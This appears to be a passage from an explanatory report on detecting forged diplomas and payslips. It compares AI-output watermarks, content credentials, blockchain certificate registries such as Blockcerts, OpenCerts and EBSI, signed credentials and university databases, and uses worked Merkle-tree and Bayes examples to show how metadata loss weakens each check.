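| Payslip as a PDF or Word file | Probably signed metadata and a watermark | Anthropic: a watermark in generated text, and signed metadata if the format is supported |

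An employer might have to run several tests on the same letter, because Anthropic's key can show that Claude was probably involved but can't detect another company's watermark. Search Engine Journal reports that Google has named OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others as partners in watermarking that works across systems. Until employers can use such a shared system, a negative result from one company's detector will give them almost no evidence of whether another company's model was used.

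### Signing genuine content

In October 2026, Government Communications, part of the UK's Cabinet Office, announced that it would test content credentials on some of its digital content over the following weeks. It invited the public, journalists and fact-checkers to inspect this content with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect. The tools would show who created an item, whether someone had edited it or used AI to generate it, and whether it came from an official government channel.

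A content credential normally names the signing software or its vendor, not the user, so the hardest of these to establish is whether an item came from an official channel. Government Communications did not explain in its announcement how its credentials would identify the government.

The trial concerns government communication with the public, which is a different problem from checking a birth certificate or tax letter. A journalist can compare a suspicious government video with the official website, but a bank that receives a tax letter from a customer usually has nothing public to compare it with, so a signature would be more useful on the letter. A department could sign its letters with an ordinary PDF signature in its own name, as Halvern could sign its diplomas, without waiting for content credentials to become common.

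As long as only some government content has a credential, a forger can send an unsigned file and the recipient has no reason to suspect it. Signing would have protected the woman in Cugir who transferred money to supposed police and bank officials only if she had known that real officials sign their documents and had checked for a signature. To make a missing signature suspicious, an issuer has to sign every document of a given type and tell people to expect a signature. Even then, Halvern's graduates from earlier years would have unsigned diplomas, and an employer would need another way to check them.

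### Where the AI marks are missing

The largest legal gap concerns models that people download and run on their own computers. Article 50 covers AI systems released under open-source licences. But according to the European Commission, it doesn't cover the developer of an open-source component, such as a model that somebody else must build into a working system. The Commission encourages these developers to include marking where feasible, but cannot require them to do so under this article. Someone who builds a private tool to forge documents is unlikely to add marks voluntarily.

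Local tools are a problem even when their makers want to comply. A program that signs files without contacting an outside service needs a secret key on the user's machine, where the user may be able to copy it. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that some local programs can't protect a key, and excuse signatories from securing it in those cases. The resulting signature is weaker evidence than one from a server that only the provider controls, because people other than the provider may be able to use the key.

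Some forged documents may also go unmarked because the AI Act may not cover every foreign provider. The Act can apply to a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU, but the European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough by itself. A forger may therefore use a system whose provider doesn't offer it in Europe, then send the result to a European employer.

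A forger who made a false diploma with AI in June 2026, the month of Solano's graduation, would have done so before the marking rule applied, and the rule doesn't add marks to existing files. Diplomas stay useful for decades, so employers will keep receiving AI-made forgeries from the years before marking, however well providers comply from now on.

Finally, many forgers don't need generative AI. Forgeries made in physical workshops like the one in Alicante, or from ready-made receipt templates, carry no AI mark. LexisNexis Risk Solutions reports one deepfake in every 100 failed identity checks. If that figure is even roughly representative, perfect marking of AI output would have helped with very few of the failures.

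### Honest users with marked documents

Many people use AI for legitimate work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of communications teams that write a press release themselves and then use Claude to clean up, translate or format it. The finished document could carry an AI mark even though people wrote the original. The same could happen to a job applicant who improves a cover letter with AI, or to a small business that uses it to lay out invoices. A forger who uses a tool that adds no mark has a file that looks less suspicious than theirs.

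Anthropic replies that its text watermark applies only to words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects the grammar in a human draft, nearly all the words remain the author's, and the corrections may be too few to carry a detectable watermark. The watermark also contains nothing that identifies the user or their organisation, so no one can use it to trace an honest author.

This answer works well for proofreading but poorly for translation. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the translation carries a watermark, as Anthropic confirms, even though the European Commission exempts translations from the marking duty. People applying for jobs or university places abroad may be especially likely to submit translated documents. File credentials have a similar problem, because they label a file as made or processed by Claude even if the applicant only asked Claude to convert its format.

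The harm from this depends on what checkers conclude from a mark. In a made-up example, an employer receives 1,000 diplomas, of which 50 are forgeries. Forgers made 20 of these with tools that add AI marks. Of the 950 genuine diplomas, 95 also have marks because their owners or universities used AI to translate or format them.

| | Forged | Genuine | Share forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mark | 20 | 95 | 17% |
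| No AI mark | 30 | 855 | 3% |
| All diplomas | 50 | 950 | 5% |

A marked diploma here has a 17% chance of being forged, compared with 5% for diplomas overall. But an employer who rejected every marked diploma would turn away 95 honest applicants to stop 20 forgers, and would still accept the other 30 forgeries. As more honest people use tools that add the mark, it becomes less useful as a sign of fraud.

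The case for marking is stronger when a document's value depends on AI not having made it. An insurer treats a photograph of a damaged car as a record of a real event, so it should not have come from an image generator. A diploma's value comes instead from the university's decision to award the degree. If Solano sends a translated diploma with an AI mark, the employer can ask for the original and check it with Halvern.

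## How blockchain registries issue and verify diplomas

Checking a diploma with the university works only while someone there can answer. Blockchain certificate registries are designed to remove this dependence by letting anyone check a diploma against a hash on a shared ledger.

Smolenski (2021), in *Blockchain for Education*, describes a blockchain as a ledger that people can add to but not edit. Many computers hold copies of it. They collect new transactions into blocks, about every ten minutes on Bitcoin, and attach each block to the one before. To add a block to Bitcoin's ledger, a computer has to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, so anyone who wanted to change an old entry would have to redo that work for its block and every later one. Bitcoin is meant for payments, but a transaction can also hold a few bytes of other data, enough for a hash.

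The best-documented registry system is Blockcerts, an open standard that the MIT Media Lab and the company Learning Machine launched in 2016. Baldi, Chiaraluce and colleagues (2019), in *Security analysis of a blockchain-based protocol for the certification of academic credentials*, call it the most widespread blockchain certificate system of its type. It works with the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains.

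### From a diploma to one hash on the ledger

A Blockcerts diploma is a structured data file with a labelled field for each item, rather than a page layout like a PDF. Solano's would contain her name, her degree and the date, and could include a diploma supplement, the standard European description of a graduate's courses and results. Two other fields would give the web addresses of Halvern's list of public keys and its list of revoked diplomas.

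The file also contains Solano's public key. Before graduation, an app on her phone generates a pair of keys, and she sends the public one to Halvern. If an employer suspects that somebody has copied her diploma, she can sign a message with her secret key to show that the diploma is hers. According to MIT's *Digital diplomas*, a graduate who loses the app's passphrase has to ask the university to reissue the diploma.

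Halvern's software then hashes each diploma. If 1,000 students graduate, writing 1,000 hashes to a public ledger would be expensive because every transaction carries a fee, so the software combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, which reduces the whole batch to one hash. The toy hash of student numbers and marks can show how this works for a batch of four.

| Student number and mark | Hash |
|---|---|
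| 417, 68 (Solano) | 91 |
| 418, 62 | 64 |
| 419, 55 | 78 |
| 420, 71 | 41 |

The software writes the hashes side by side in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results:

H(9164) = 45

H(7841) = 39

H(4539) = 59

The final number, 59, is the Merkle root. It depends on all four diplomas, because changing any mark changes a hash in the table and, with a real hash function, every result computed from it. Halvern writes only the root to the ledger.

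Solano can connect her diploma to the root without her classmates' diplomas. She needs only 64, the hash next to hers, and 39, the combined hash of the other pair. These two numbers are her Merkle proof. An employer can compute 91 from her diploma, combine it with 64 to get 45, then combine 45 with 39 to get 59, the root.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of diplomas it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. For N diplomas, the proof needs:

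log₂ N hashes, rounded up

A hash tree for 1,000 diplomas needs ten levels, because nine levels hold only 512 diplomas (2⁹) and ten hold 1,024 (2¹⁰). A proof needs one hash per level, and each SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the proof is 320 bytes long. For a million diplomas, it would be only twice as long.

Halvern sends the root to Bitcoin in a transaction from its own address, a short identifier that Bitcoin software derives from a public key. One transaction is enough for a batch of any size. The issuing software, Blockcerts' *cert-issuer*, then adds a receipt to each diploma. According to its documentation, the receipt contains the transaction's identifier, the Merkle root, the hash of the diploma and the Merkle proof. Solano receives a single file with the diploma and the receipt.

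### The employer's checks

Blockcerts' *Verification Process* describes what the employer's software has to do. The software first removes the receipt, which was added after Halvern hashed the diploma. It puts the remaining fields into a standard order, since the same data in a different order would give a different hash. It then hashes the result and compares it with the hash in the receipt.

Next, the software uses the Merkle proof to compute the root. It then uses the transaction identifier to find Halvern's transaction on the ledger and compares the root recorded there with the computed one.

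Suppose Solano changes her mark from 68 to 86. Her diploma's hash is now 89 instead of 91. The software combines 89 with 64 and gets 60, then combines 60 with 39 and gets 51. The ledger still has 59, so the diploma fails verification. She could edit the receipt to match her new mark, but she can't edit the ledger. Her classmates' diplomas still pass, because their proofs lead to 59.

Halvern can't edit the ledger either, so if a clerk types the wrong mark, the university has to revoke the diploma and issue a corrected one in a new batch.

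A matching root shows that the diploma has not changed since somebody put its hash on the ledger. To identify that person or institution, the software takes the address that sent the transaction and looks for it at the URL in the diploma, where Halvern lists its keys with their start and end dates. The address must be on the list and must have been in force on the day of the transaction, though the key may have expired since. In Blockcerts' own example, a certificate that a university issued in October 2016 remains valid although the key expired in January 2017.

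Finally, the software checks whether the diploma has expired and whether it is on Halvern's revocation list. An entry on this list can include a reason, and Blockcerts gives "Honor code violation" and "Issued in error" as examples. An employer would learn from this list that Halvern had revoked Solano's degree for plagiarism.

These checks depend on more than the ledger. Few employers keep their own copy of Bitcoin's ledger, so the software looks up the record on a website that does. A hacked or dishonest website could return a false answer. Blockcerts recommends considering a setting that requires two such services to agree, but the default is one, to make it easier for developers to experiment. Employers also have to run the software themselves. Blockcerts warns that a forger could imitate the web version of a certificate, which may have its own "verify" button.

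### Keeping personal data off the ledger

Halvern puts only the Merkle root on the ledger, not the diplomas themselves, because anyone can read a public blockchain and nobody can delete an entry. If it published Solano's name and mark there, a stranger could look them up in 2060, and neither she nor the university could remove them. A typing error would also be permanent. With only the root on the ledger, Solano can show her diploma to one employer without showing it to anyone else.

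A hash doesn't always hide the data it was made from. Solano's Merkle proof includes the hash of the diploma next to hers. Someone who has the proof and knows everything in that classmate's diploma except the mark could hash a version with each of the 101 possible marks and look for a match. A long random identifier in each diploma, like those in Blockcerts' examples, prevents this because the snooper would have to guess the identifier too.

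When the employer's software downloads Halvern's key list and revocation list, the university's web server can record that somebody is checking a Halvern diploma. As long as the lists are the same for every graduate, the record cannot show whose diploma it is.

### Tying a key to a real university

Every step up to the Merkle root would work equally well for a university that doesn't exist, because Blockcerts lets anyone issue certificates without registering and doesn't certify who owns a key. The web page with Halvern's keys fills this gap only if it belongs to Halvern, and the software takes the page's address from the diploma itself. An employer therefore has to decide whether that address is the university's.

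Blockcerts' developers know about this weakness. Salas asked on the Blockcerts forum how to confirm that an issuer was legitimate (*How to Securely Verify a Blockcert Credentials?*), and the person who replied called this question "trickier" and said that work on it was in progress. Researchers have already shown that forgers can exploit the weakness.

OpenCerts, which Singapore's government technology agency developed with local institutions, uses internet domain names instead. Every domain has public records that only its owner can change. A university adds a record giving its address on the Ethereum blockchain, and the checking software looks for that record. According to the setup guide *Set up your DNS TXT record*, the employer then sees a line like "Certificate issued by exampleschool.com". The employer can compare that name with the university's own website, which makes this better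 than a key list on an unspecified web page. But the record proves only control of the domain, and a diploma mill can own a domain, as can someone who registers a name one letter away from Halvern's. Singaporean institutions have a further safeguard, a registry maintained by the government agency SkillsFuture Singapore.

OpenAttestation, the software behind OpenCerts, reports separately on whether a document is intact, whether the issuer has published it and who the issuer is. Its documentation includes a document that passes the first test but fails the other two because the issuer never published it on Ethereum's main network. An employer who saw only the first result would accept a file that nobody had formally issued. OpenAttestation also lets graduates hide some fields and still prove where the document came from. With Blockcerts, by contrast, a graduate who wants to show her degree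 but not her marks needs two separate certificates.

Block.co, a company that grew out of the University of Nicosia in Cyprus, puts its receipt inside an ordinary PDF and a Merkle root on Bitcoin. *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system* (Zonneveld, Rafaiani and Baldi, 2026) explains that Block.co can identify issuers through a central list that the company keeps or through a text file on the issuer's own website. The text file has the same weakness as the Blockcerts key list. With the central list, the employer trusts Block.co to have checked who Halvern is, much as it would trust a certificate authority.

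The European Blockchain Services Infrastructure (EBSI), a network that EU member states run together, uses its ledger to hold universities' public keys and accreditations instead of the diplomas themselves. EBSI's *Building trusted digital credentials through shared trust infrastructure* (2026) describes a chain of authority that could start with an education ministry. The ministry authorises a national accreditation body, which authorises Halvern to issue certain types of diploma. Halvern signs Solano's diploma, and she keeps it in a digital wallet. Her employer checks the signature with the key from the ledger, then follows the accreditations back to a ministry that it recognises. Universities can also choose to store evidence of each diploma on the ledger, according to slides on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

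Of these designs, only EBSI's checks whether the issuer has the right to award the degree. A diploma mill with its own domain and a valid key would fail this check because it would have no accreditation to show. EBSI itself does not decide which institutions should be accredited.

| System | What connects a key to a university | What goes on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Blockcerts | A web page that the diploma points to | The Merkle root of a batch |
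| OpenCerts | A record in the university's domain | Hashes of certificates |
| Block.co | The company's list, or a file on the issuer's website | The Merkle root of a batch |
| EBSI | Accreditation by a recognised authority | Issuers' keys and accreditations |

### Which systems are in use in 2026

MIT first offered Blockcerts diplomas to 111 graduates in a 2017 pilot and was still issuing them in September 2026. The digital diplomas remain optional, and every graduate receives a paper one. Hyland, a software company that bought Learning Machine in 2020, sells a commercial version of Blockcerts. Web of Trust's *Hyland Experience Credentials*, an entry in a directory of identity projects, lists Malta's government and the US Federation of State Medical Boards among the users.

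OpenCerts seems to be much closer to a national system. According to Web of Trust's *OpenCerts*, 18 educational institutions in Singapore use it, for school examinations as well as degrees. Singapore Polytechnic, according to its *Digital Certificates on OpenCert*, offers digital versions of diplomas going back to its May 2007 graduation ceremony, a decade before work on OpenCerts began. Halvern could do the same for its older graduates, whose diplomas have no signature. The ledger would show when the university added each diploma, not the date of the degree.

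The University of Nicosia says in *Blockchain-based certifications* that it has put all its diplomas on Bitcoin since 2017. It also says that Block.co has secured millions of documents and that more than 100 organisations trust Block.co. But in June 2026, Block.co temporarily suspended its verification service after Zonneveld and colleagues reported, for the second time, a flaw that let forged certificates pass. The hashes were still on Bitcoin's ledger, but employers who relied on Block.co's website lost their usual way to check them.

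EBSI is the most recent of these to become a working service. It lists 20 computers, or nodes, in its production network, each with an independent operator. It announced its "business launch" on 22 October 2026, so universities have had little time to adopt it.

These figures on issuers, documents and computers don't show how often employers run the checks. A registry can't stop a forged diploma if the employer only looks at the page, which is more likely with paper copies. Singapore Polytechnic warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that printing an OpenCerts certificate removes its protection, and that printed copies should not count as authentic.

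### Signed credentials without a ledger

Halvern could instead give Solano a signed digital diploma that software can check without a blockchain. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a common format for this called Verifiable Credentials. Version 2.0 became a W3C standard in May 2025, as Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C Standard* reported. EBSI's design and newer versions of Blockcerts combine the format with a ledger.

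Revocation doesn't require a ledger either. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* describes a status list made of bits. In a simple version, Solano's diploma gives her position in the list, say 417, and Halvern changes bit 417 from 0 to 1 if it revokes her degree. The list for 1,000 graduates would take up 125 bytes. Because the employer downloads the whole list, Halvern doesn't learn which graduate the employer is checking.

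The employer still has to check whether the key is Halvern's, as it does with a blockchain. Several organisations are building lists for this purpose. *DCC Members Registry Governance*, a draft from the Digital Credentials Consortium, an MIT-based group of universities, describes a list of members and the identifiers they use to sign credentials. *Recognized Entities v1.0* (Johnson Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026), a W3C working draft, proposes a standard way to publish who is recognised for which actions. A ministry could publish such a list on an ordinary website and do much of what EBSI does.

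EU law also covers signatures by organisations, which it calls electronic seals. Europass, the EU's service for CVs and qualifications, uses them for its digital credentials. The strongest kind, the "qualified" seal, requires a certificate from a provider that is on a member state's public list and is audited at least every 24 months. TRUE Original, a company that sells such seals, quotes these rules on its page *eIDAS Qualified Electronic Seal for University Diplomas*. Under one of its arrangements, the company seals the diploma with its own certificate, and the university is the named issuer but has no seal. The seal then identifies the supplier, not the university, as with a content credential from Larkfield Software.

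### Asking the university's database

Even more simply, Halvern can keep a database of its graduates and let employers query it. This needs no special file, so it works for paper diplomas and for graduates from 1985. The university can correct an error or revoke a degree in one place. A query will expose a diploma forged for somebody who never enrolled, provided that the employer contacts the real Halvern and nobody has tampered with the database.

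The drawbacks become clearer when many universities and employers are involved. EBSI points out that each university has to run a secure service for decades, and that an employer that recruits internationally may have to deal with hundreds of them. The university may also learn where its graduates are applying for jobs. Zonneveld and colleagues note that the database is a single point of failure. If Halvern closes and nobody takes over its records, employers have nothing to query.

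### What the ledger adds

When the University of Nicosia recorded its first certificates on a blockchain, for an online course on digital currencies, it promised on the course website that people could authenticate them even if the university and its website disappeared, according to CoinDesk's *University of Nicosia Issues Block-Chain Verified Certificates*.

A Blockcerts diploma may be only partly verifiable after its issuer closes. Suppose Halvern closes in 2035 and its website goes offline. Solano's next employer can still follow her Merkle proof to the root on Bitcoin, which shows that the diploma hasn't changed since 2026. But the key list and the revocation list were on Halvern's website. Unless somebody has preserved them, the employer can't tell whose key sent the transaction or whether Halvern later revoked the degree.

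The University of Nicosia's protocol avoids half of this problem by putting revocations on the ledger as well, but the employer still needs another source to confirm who owned the address. A Bitcoin transaction of the type the protocol uses has room for 80 bytes of data, of which 8 identify the protocol and the operation and 32 identify the batch. The remaining 40 bytes fit two shortened hashes, so each transaction can revoke at most two diplomas. The university considers this a minor inconvenience because revocations are rare.

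A signed PDF can also be verified after its issuer is gone. It contains Halvern's certificate, so the employer's software can check the signature without Halvern's website if it trusts the certificate authority. Recent revocation information may be unavailable, however. The ledger therefore has a large advantage over a university database here, but only a fairly small one over a good signature.

A stronger argument for a ledger is that it records when a diploma was issued. If a thief copies Halvern's key in 2028, they can sign a diploma and date it 2026, and a plain signature won't reveal the false date. A ledger will, because the transaction appears among those from 2028. If Halvern has withdrawn the key by then, the diploma fails verification. A timestamp authority offers similar protection for content credentials and PDF signatures, but the Blockcerts project objects that this means trusting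 a third party. To falsify a date on Bitcoin, somebody would have to rewrite the chain, which would take an enormous amount of computing power.

A public record also makes some abuses easier to notice. A thief with Halvern's key could sign PDFs for months without the university knowing, but anyone who watches Halvern's Bitcoin address can see every batch issued from it. If Halvern itself invented a 2016 degree for a politician, it could not backdate the hash by ten years. The late date would give an employer reason to ask about the degree, but it wouldn't prove fraud, since Singapore Polytechnic's older diplomas have late dates for innocent reasons.

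These benefits don't help against somebody who impersonates Halvern with a new key and address, because Halvern has no reason to watch an address it doesn't know about. Zonneveld and colleagues conclude that a fully decentralised system for credentials is infeasible, because somebody has to connect the digital identity with the real institution. They argue that once a trusted authority does that, ordinary certificates could replace the blockchain. This is a serious objection to Blockcerts and Block.co, whose main attraction is that employers shouldn't have to rely on a central authority.

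Diplomas also don't have the problem that blockchains solve. Smolenski, who wrote for the OECD while working at Hyland, argues that blockchains are mainly useful for helping parties who don't trust one another to agree. People who exchange digital money need this because a dishonest buyer may try to spend the same coin twice. Nobody can spend a degree twice, and only Halvern can decide whether it awarded one. Halvern's signature gives employers most of the information they need if they trust Halvern, and keeping a permanent copy of its statement won't make the statement true if they don't.

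A single university could get most of the protection from a simpler system that uses a signature in its own name, a trusted timestamp and a well-kept revocation list. A ledger is easier to justify when employers have reason to worry that an issuer will rewrite its records, or when many countries need a common directory of universities and none wants another to control it. EBSI is an example of the second case, although signed national lists might serve employers just as well.

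## What happens when the metadata is removed

A signature can reveal changes to a file, but the signature itself can be removed. C2PA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against the complete removal of a manifest. Removal isn't always malicious. Solano's PDF may leave Halvern with a manifest and reach the employer without one because a program along the way didn't recognise the manifest.

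### How files lose their history

A manifest is stored in a file separately from the words and pictures that people see. Websites often make smaller copies of uploaded photographs for phones and slow connections. The software decodes the picture, shrinks it and writes a new file, which has no manifest unless the programmers arranged for one. Converting a Word file to PDF can also remove the manifest, as can a recruitment system that copies the text of a CV into its own form. A printout has no metadata, and a scanner can record only the scan, not the document's earlier history.

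A website that shrinks a picture has to sign a new manifest that lists the original as an ingredient. Copying the old manifest into the new file isn't enough, because its hard binding matches only the original bytes. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing a single bit breaks the binding. C2PA (2025) gives social media as a common example of platforms that alter files without signing a new manifest.

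Keeping manifests also costs money. Goedecke's mid-2026 blog post *C2PA only works if everything is signed* puts their size at tens or hundreds of kilobytes per file. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion uploads would take up 100 terabytes.

People often send documents in ways that are less likely to remove metadata, such as email. An attachment normally arrives with its bytes unchanged, so Solano's diploma is more likely to keep its manifest if she emails the PDF than if she posts a picture of it online.

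### Tests of social media platforms

Since October 2025, journalists and researchers have uploaded AI-made images and videos to see whether platforms would recognise them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test with one clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger audit the same month and published a second in March 2026. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested the output of ten AI tools on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

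| Published | Uploads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One video, on eight platforms | One platform disclosed that the clip was synthetic; none kept the credential |
| October 2025 | 516 posts, on five platforms | Platforms correctly labelled 169 posts (33%) |
| March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images |
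| September 2026 | Output of ten AI tools, on four platforms | Platforms labelled 61% of uploads that had standard provenance signals |

Most of these figures measure whether platforms label videos, but a platform can read a manifest, add the label and then discard the manifest. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip the signals after upload, so even a labelled video may have no credential when somebody downloads it and sends it on. The missing credential matters more to an employer or insurer than the label does, because they receive the file without the web page that shows the label.

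The rise from 33% to 61% is not a reliable trend because the tests used different tools and platforms. Indicator did find that every platform except Instagram improved between its two audits. But among posts by ordinary users, Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes their experts identified in sensitive subject areas. These posts had a median of 160,000 views.

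Some of the labels were missing because platforms did not read metadata that was present. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's AI tool put its AI label in an ordinary metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in C2PA manifests. Instagram seemed to read only the ordinary field and LinkedIn only the manifests. Pinterest read both but missed Google's labels because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA format. An employer's software could likewise fail to read an intact manifest on a diploma.

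None of these tests used diplomas or payslips, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of recruitment portals or banks' upload forms. The results show that large companies lose or ignore credentials even after promising to support them, but employers can't infer from these results how often this happens to documents.

Legislation may help preserve provenance metadata on social media. According to Young and colleagues, writing in January 2026, California's AI Transparency Act will require large online platforms to retain standard provenance data from January 2027, as far as this is technically feasible. The requirement wouldn't prevent a program on an applicant's own computer from removing the data.

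### Why a missing AI mark differs from a missing diploma record

An AI mark is evidence against a forger, who has no reason to restore it if a website strips it by accident. A registry record is evidence in Solano's favour, and a forger usually has no genuine one to produce. If her employer can't find a record, she will want to send the original file again or ask Halvern for help.

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large this difference can be. Let F mean that a diploma is forged, G that it is genuine, and M that the mark or record is missing. Then:

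P(F | M) = P(M | F) × P(F) / [P(M | F) × P(F) + P(M | G) × P(G)]

P(F | M) is the probability that a diploma is forged if its mark or record is missing. P(M | F) is the share of forged diplomas that lack a mark or record, and P(M | G) is the share of genuine diplomas that lack one.

All the figures that follow are invented. As in the earlier example of 1,000 diplomas, 5% are forged. In that example, 40% of forgeries and 10% of genuine diplomas had an AI mark. Suppose now that most marks disappear before the files arrive, leaving them on 6% of forgeries and 2% of genuine diplomas. For a diploma without a mark, the calculation is:

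0.94 × 0.05 / (0.94 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 4.8%

The employer has learned almost nothing, since the probability of forgery was 5% to begin with.

Now suppose that the employer looks for a registry record instead, and that 99% of forged diplomas and 1% of genuine ones lack one:

0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 84%

The same results in numbers of diplomas:

| Out of 10,000 diplomas | Forged | Genuine | Share forged |
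|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| No AI mark | 470 | 9,310 | 4.8% |
| No registry record | 495 | 95 | 84% |

Forged and genuine diplomas are almost equally likely to lack an AI mark, but forged ones are 99 times as likely to lack a registry record. Still, 95 of the 590 people without a record are honest graduates, whose records may be missing because of a clerical error. The employer has good reason to call Halvern, but not to reject the applicant immediately.

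The second result also depends on the registry being nearly complete. If Halvern has never registered its diplomas from before 2017, every 1998 diploma lacks a record, whether forged or genuine, so a missing record leaves the probability of forgery at 5%. The same is true of a university that has never joined a registry. An employer who doesn't know which institutions and years the registry covers could wrongly accuse graduates whose genuine diplomas were never registered. Forgers also have a reason to claim degrees from the years the registry leaves out.

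Ordinary handling can also make a registered diploma look unregistered. The ledger keeps the Merkle root, but the receipt linking a Blockcerts diploma to that root is stored in the diploma file and can be lost like other metadata. Re-saving a PDF may also change its hash, so that it no longer matches the registered one. The employer should therefore ask for the original file before concluding that no record exists.

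### Finding the manifest again

C2PA addresses lost metadata by keeping a copy of the manifest elsewhere and using a soft binding, which can be a watermark or a fingerprint, to find it. It calls a credential with this protection a durable content credential. The US National Security Agency and its partners describe durable credentials as using both a watermark and a fingerprint alongside the signed metadata (NSA, 2025).

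Suppose Larkfield's program makes an identity card with a colour photograph for each Halvern student. It hides an identifier in Solano's photograph as a watermark and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository under that identifier. Later, a website strips the manifest from the card. The employer's validator reads the watermark, sends the identifier to the repository and retrieves the manifest.

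A fingerprint is computed from the visible content and needs no hidden mark. Unlike an ordinary hash, it is meant to be the same or nearly the same for similar pictures. A simple method would divide a picture into large squares and record whether each is mostly light or mostly dark. Shrinking the picture would change nearly all its bytes but few of the squares. The validator could then search the repository for a similar fingerprint, though C2PA recommends that a person review the match because different pictures can have similar fingerprints.

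The recovered manifest may prove less than the original did. It contains the hash of the original file, which won't match if the website has shrunk the picture. The employer can then learn where the picture probably came from, but can't confirm that its content is unchanged. Confirming that would require the website to have removed only the manifest and left the rest of the file alone.

Someone also has to run the repository. C2PA specifies how to query a repository but does not require a central one, and in 2025 its members were still discussing how a validator should find the right repository. A diploma may need checking in 40 years, so the repository would have to last as long as the university database that registries were supposed to make unnecessary. Some systems also create a privacy risk by requiring the employer to upload the whole document for the search, while others can extract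 the identifier locally and send only that. Neither kind of search helps with a forgery from a tool that never added a manifest.

### Text and black-and-white pages

Watermarks and fingerprints work better on photographs than on typical documents. A photograph contains many shades of colour, so software can alter thousands of them slightly without anyone noticing. A page scanned in black and white has only two shades, and turning a white dot black may be visible. Young and colleagues note a lack of robust watermarking techniques for such images. Halvern could print a coloured crest on its diploma and watermark that, but somebody could still alter the grade beside it without changing the crest.

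Fingerprints are unsuitable for the opposite reason. A fingerprint that ignores small changes is useful for finding a resized photograph, but a small change can be enough to forge a diploma. Solano's diploma shares a layout, a crest and most of its words with her classmates' diplomas, so such a fingerprint might not distinguish them. It might also stay the same if she changed her mark from 68 to 86, because only two digits in one small part of the page would swap places.

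A text watermark can survive copying, but it must contain an identifier to lead back to a manifest, not just show that a model chose the words. Each choice between two equally good words holds at most one bit, so distinguishing a million documents takes at least 20 choices, and more if the identifier has to survive some editing. A reference letter might have enough of these choices, but a receipt probably wouldn't. Young and colleagues add that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing.

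Fairoze and colleagues explain why it is hard to design a mark with three properties at once: nobody can forge it without the secret key, it survives ordinary changes to the picture, and anyone can check it. Signed metadata can't be forged without the key and anyone can check it, but it doesn't survive ordinary changes. Watermarks can survive them, but companies generally restrict access to their detectors because publishing the detectors would weaken security. As of February 2025, no scheme had all three properties.

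The researchers proved that such a scheme is possible if its components are good enough. The issuer would compute a fingerprint of the picture, sign it, and hide the fingerprint and signature in the picture as a watermark. A validator would check the signature and then compare the hidden fingerprint with a new one computed from the picture. However, attackers could make different pictures produce matching fingerprints, even with the best fingerprinting methods the researchers tested. Better fingerprints may solve this for photographs. Diplomas have a much stricter requirement, because the fingerprint would also have to match after scanning but not after a change of one digit.

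### Microsoft's assessment of the combined methods

In their January 2026 report, Young and colleagues examined whether combining signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints would give more reliable answers. They assumed favourable conditions, with Microsoft generating and signing the content on its own secure servers and keeping linked databases for all three methods. They listed what a validator might find after various attacks and errors, such as a missing manifest but a watermark that led to a stored copy, or a manifest that did not match the file.

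Of the 60 combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one Microsoft had signed. In 16 of them, the file still had a valid manifest with a matching hash. In the other four, the attached manifest was missing or did not match, but a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash did match. Neither a fingerprint alone nor a watermark without a matching hash was ever enough for high confidence.

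Some combinations are far more common than others, so these numbers don't mean that validation succeeds a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence until C2PA becomes more widespread. The results also depend on the favourable assumptions. If Larkfield's program signs diplomas on an ordinary office computer, someone who controls that computer may be able to make it sign false information.

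The researchers recommend that public validation tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that investigators get access to the weaker ones. This makes sense for social media users, who may read "watermark found" as "genuine". It is less clearly right for an employer, who can follow up. If a watermark leads to a Halvern manifest but the hash doesn't match, the employer can ask for the original PDF. With a blank result, the employer wouldn't know to ask. But the tool would need to explain the mismatch. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that manifest and watermark checks can contradict each other because they are independent.

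The 60 combinations cover images, audio and video, which Young and colleagues focus on because the methods are more reliable there than for text. For text, they say that secure metadata works only in formats that can hold it, such as PDF and Office documents, and that watermarks may produce too many errors for many uses. Their main result therefore doesn't apply to a typical payslip, whose best protection is still a signature on the original file.

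If a file has lost all its marks, an AI detector can still look for signs that a model made it. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors may be about 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, 5% of them AI-made, and the detector is wrong about 5% of each kind. The detector will flag 475 AI-made photographs and 475 real ones, so half of the flagged customers will be honest. Detectors also get worse when attackers adapt to them, and the researchers warn that people will be most inclined to trust a wrong result when it comes from one of the best detectors.

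### Does everything have to be signed?

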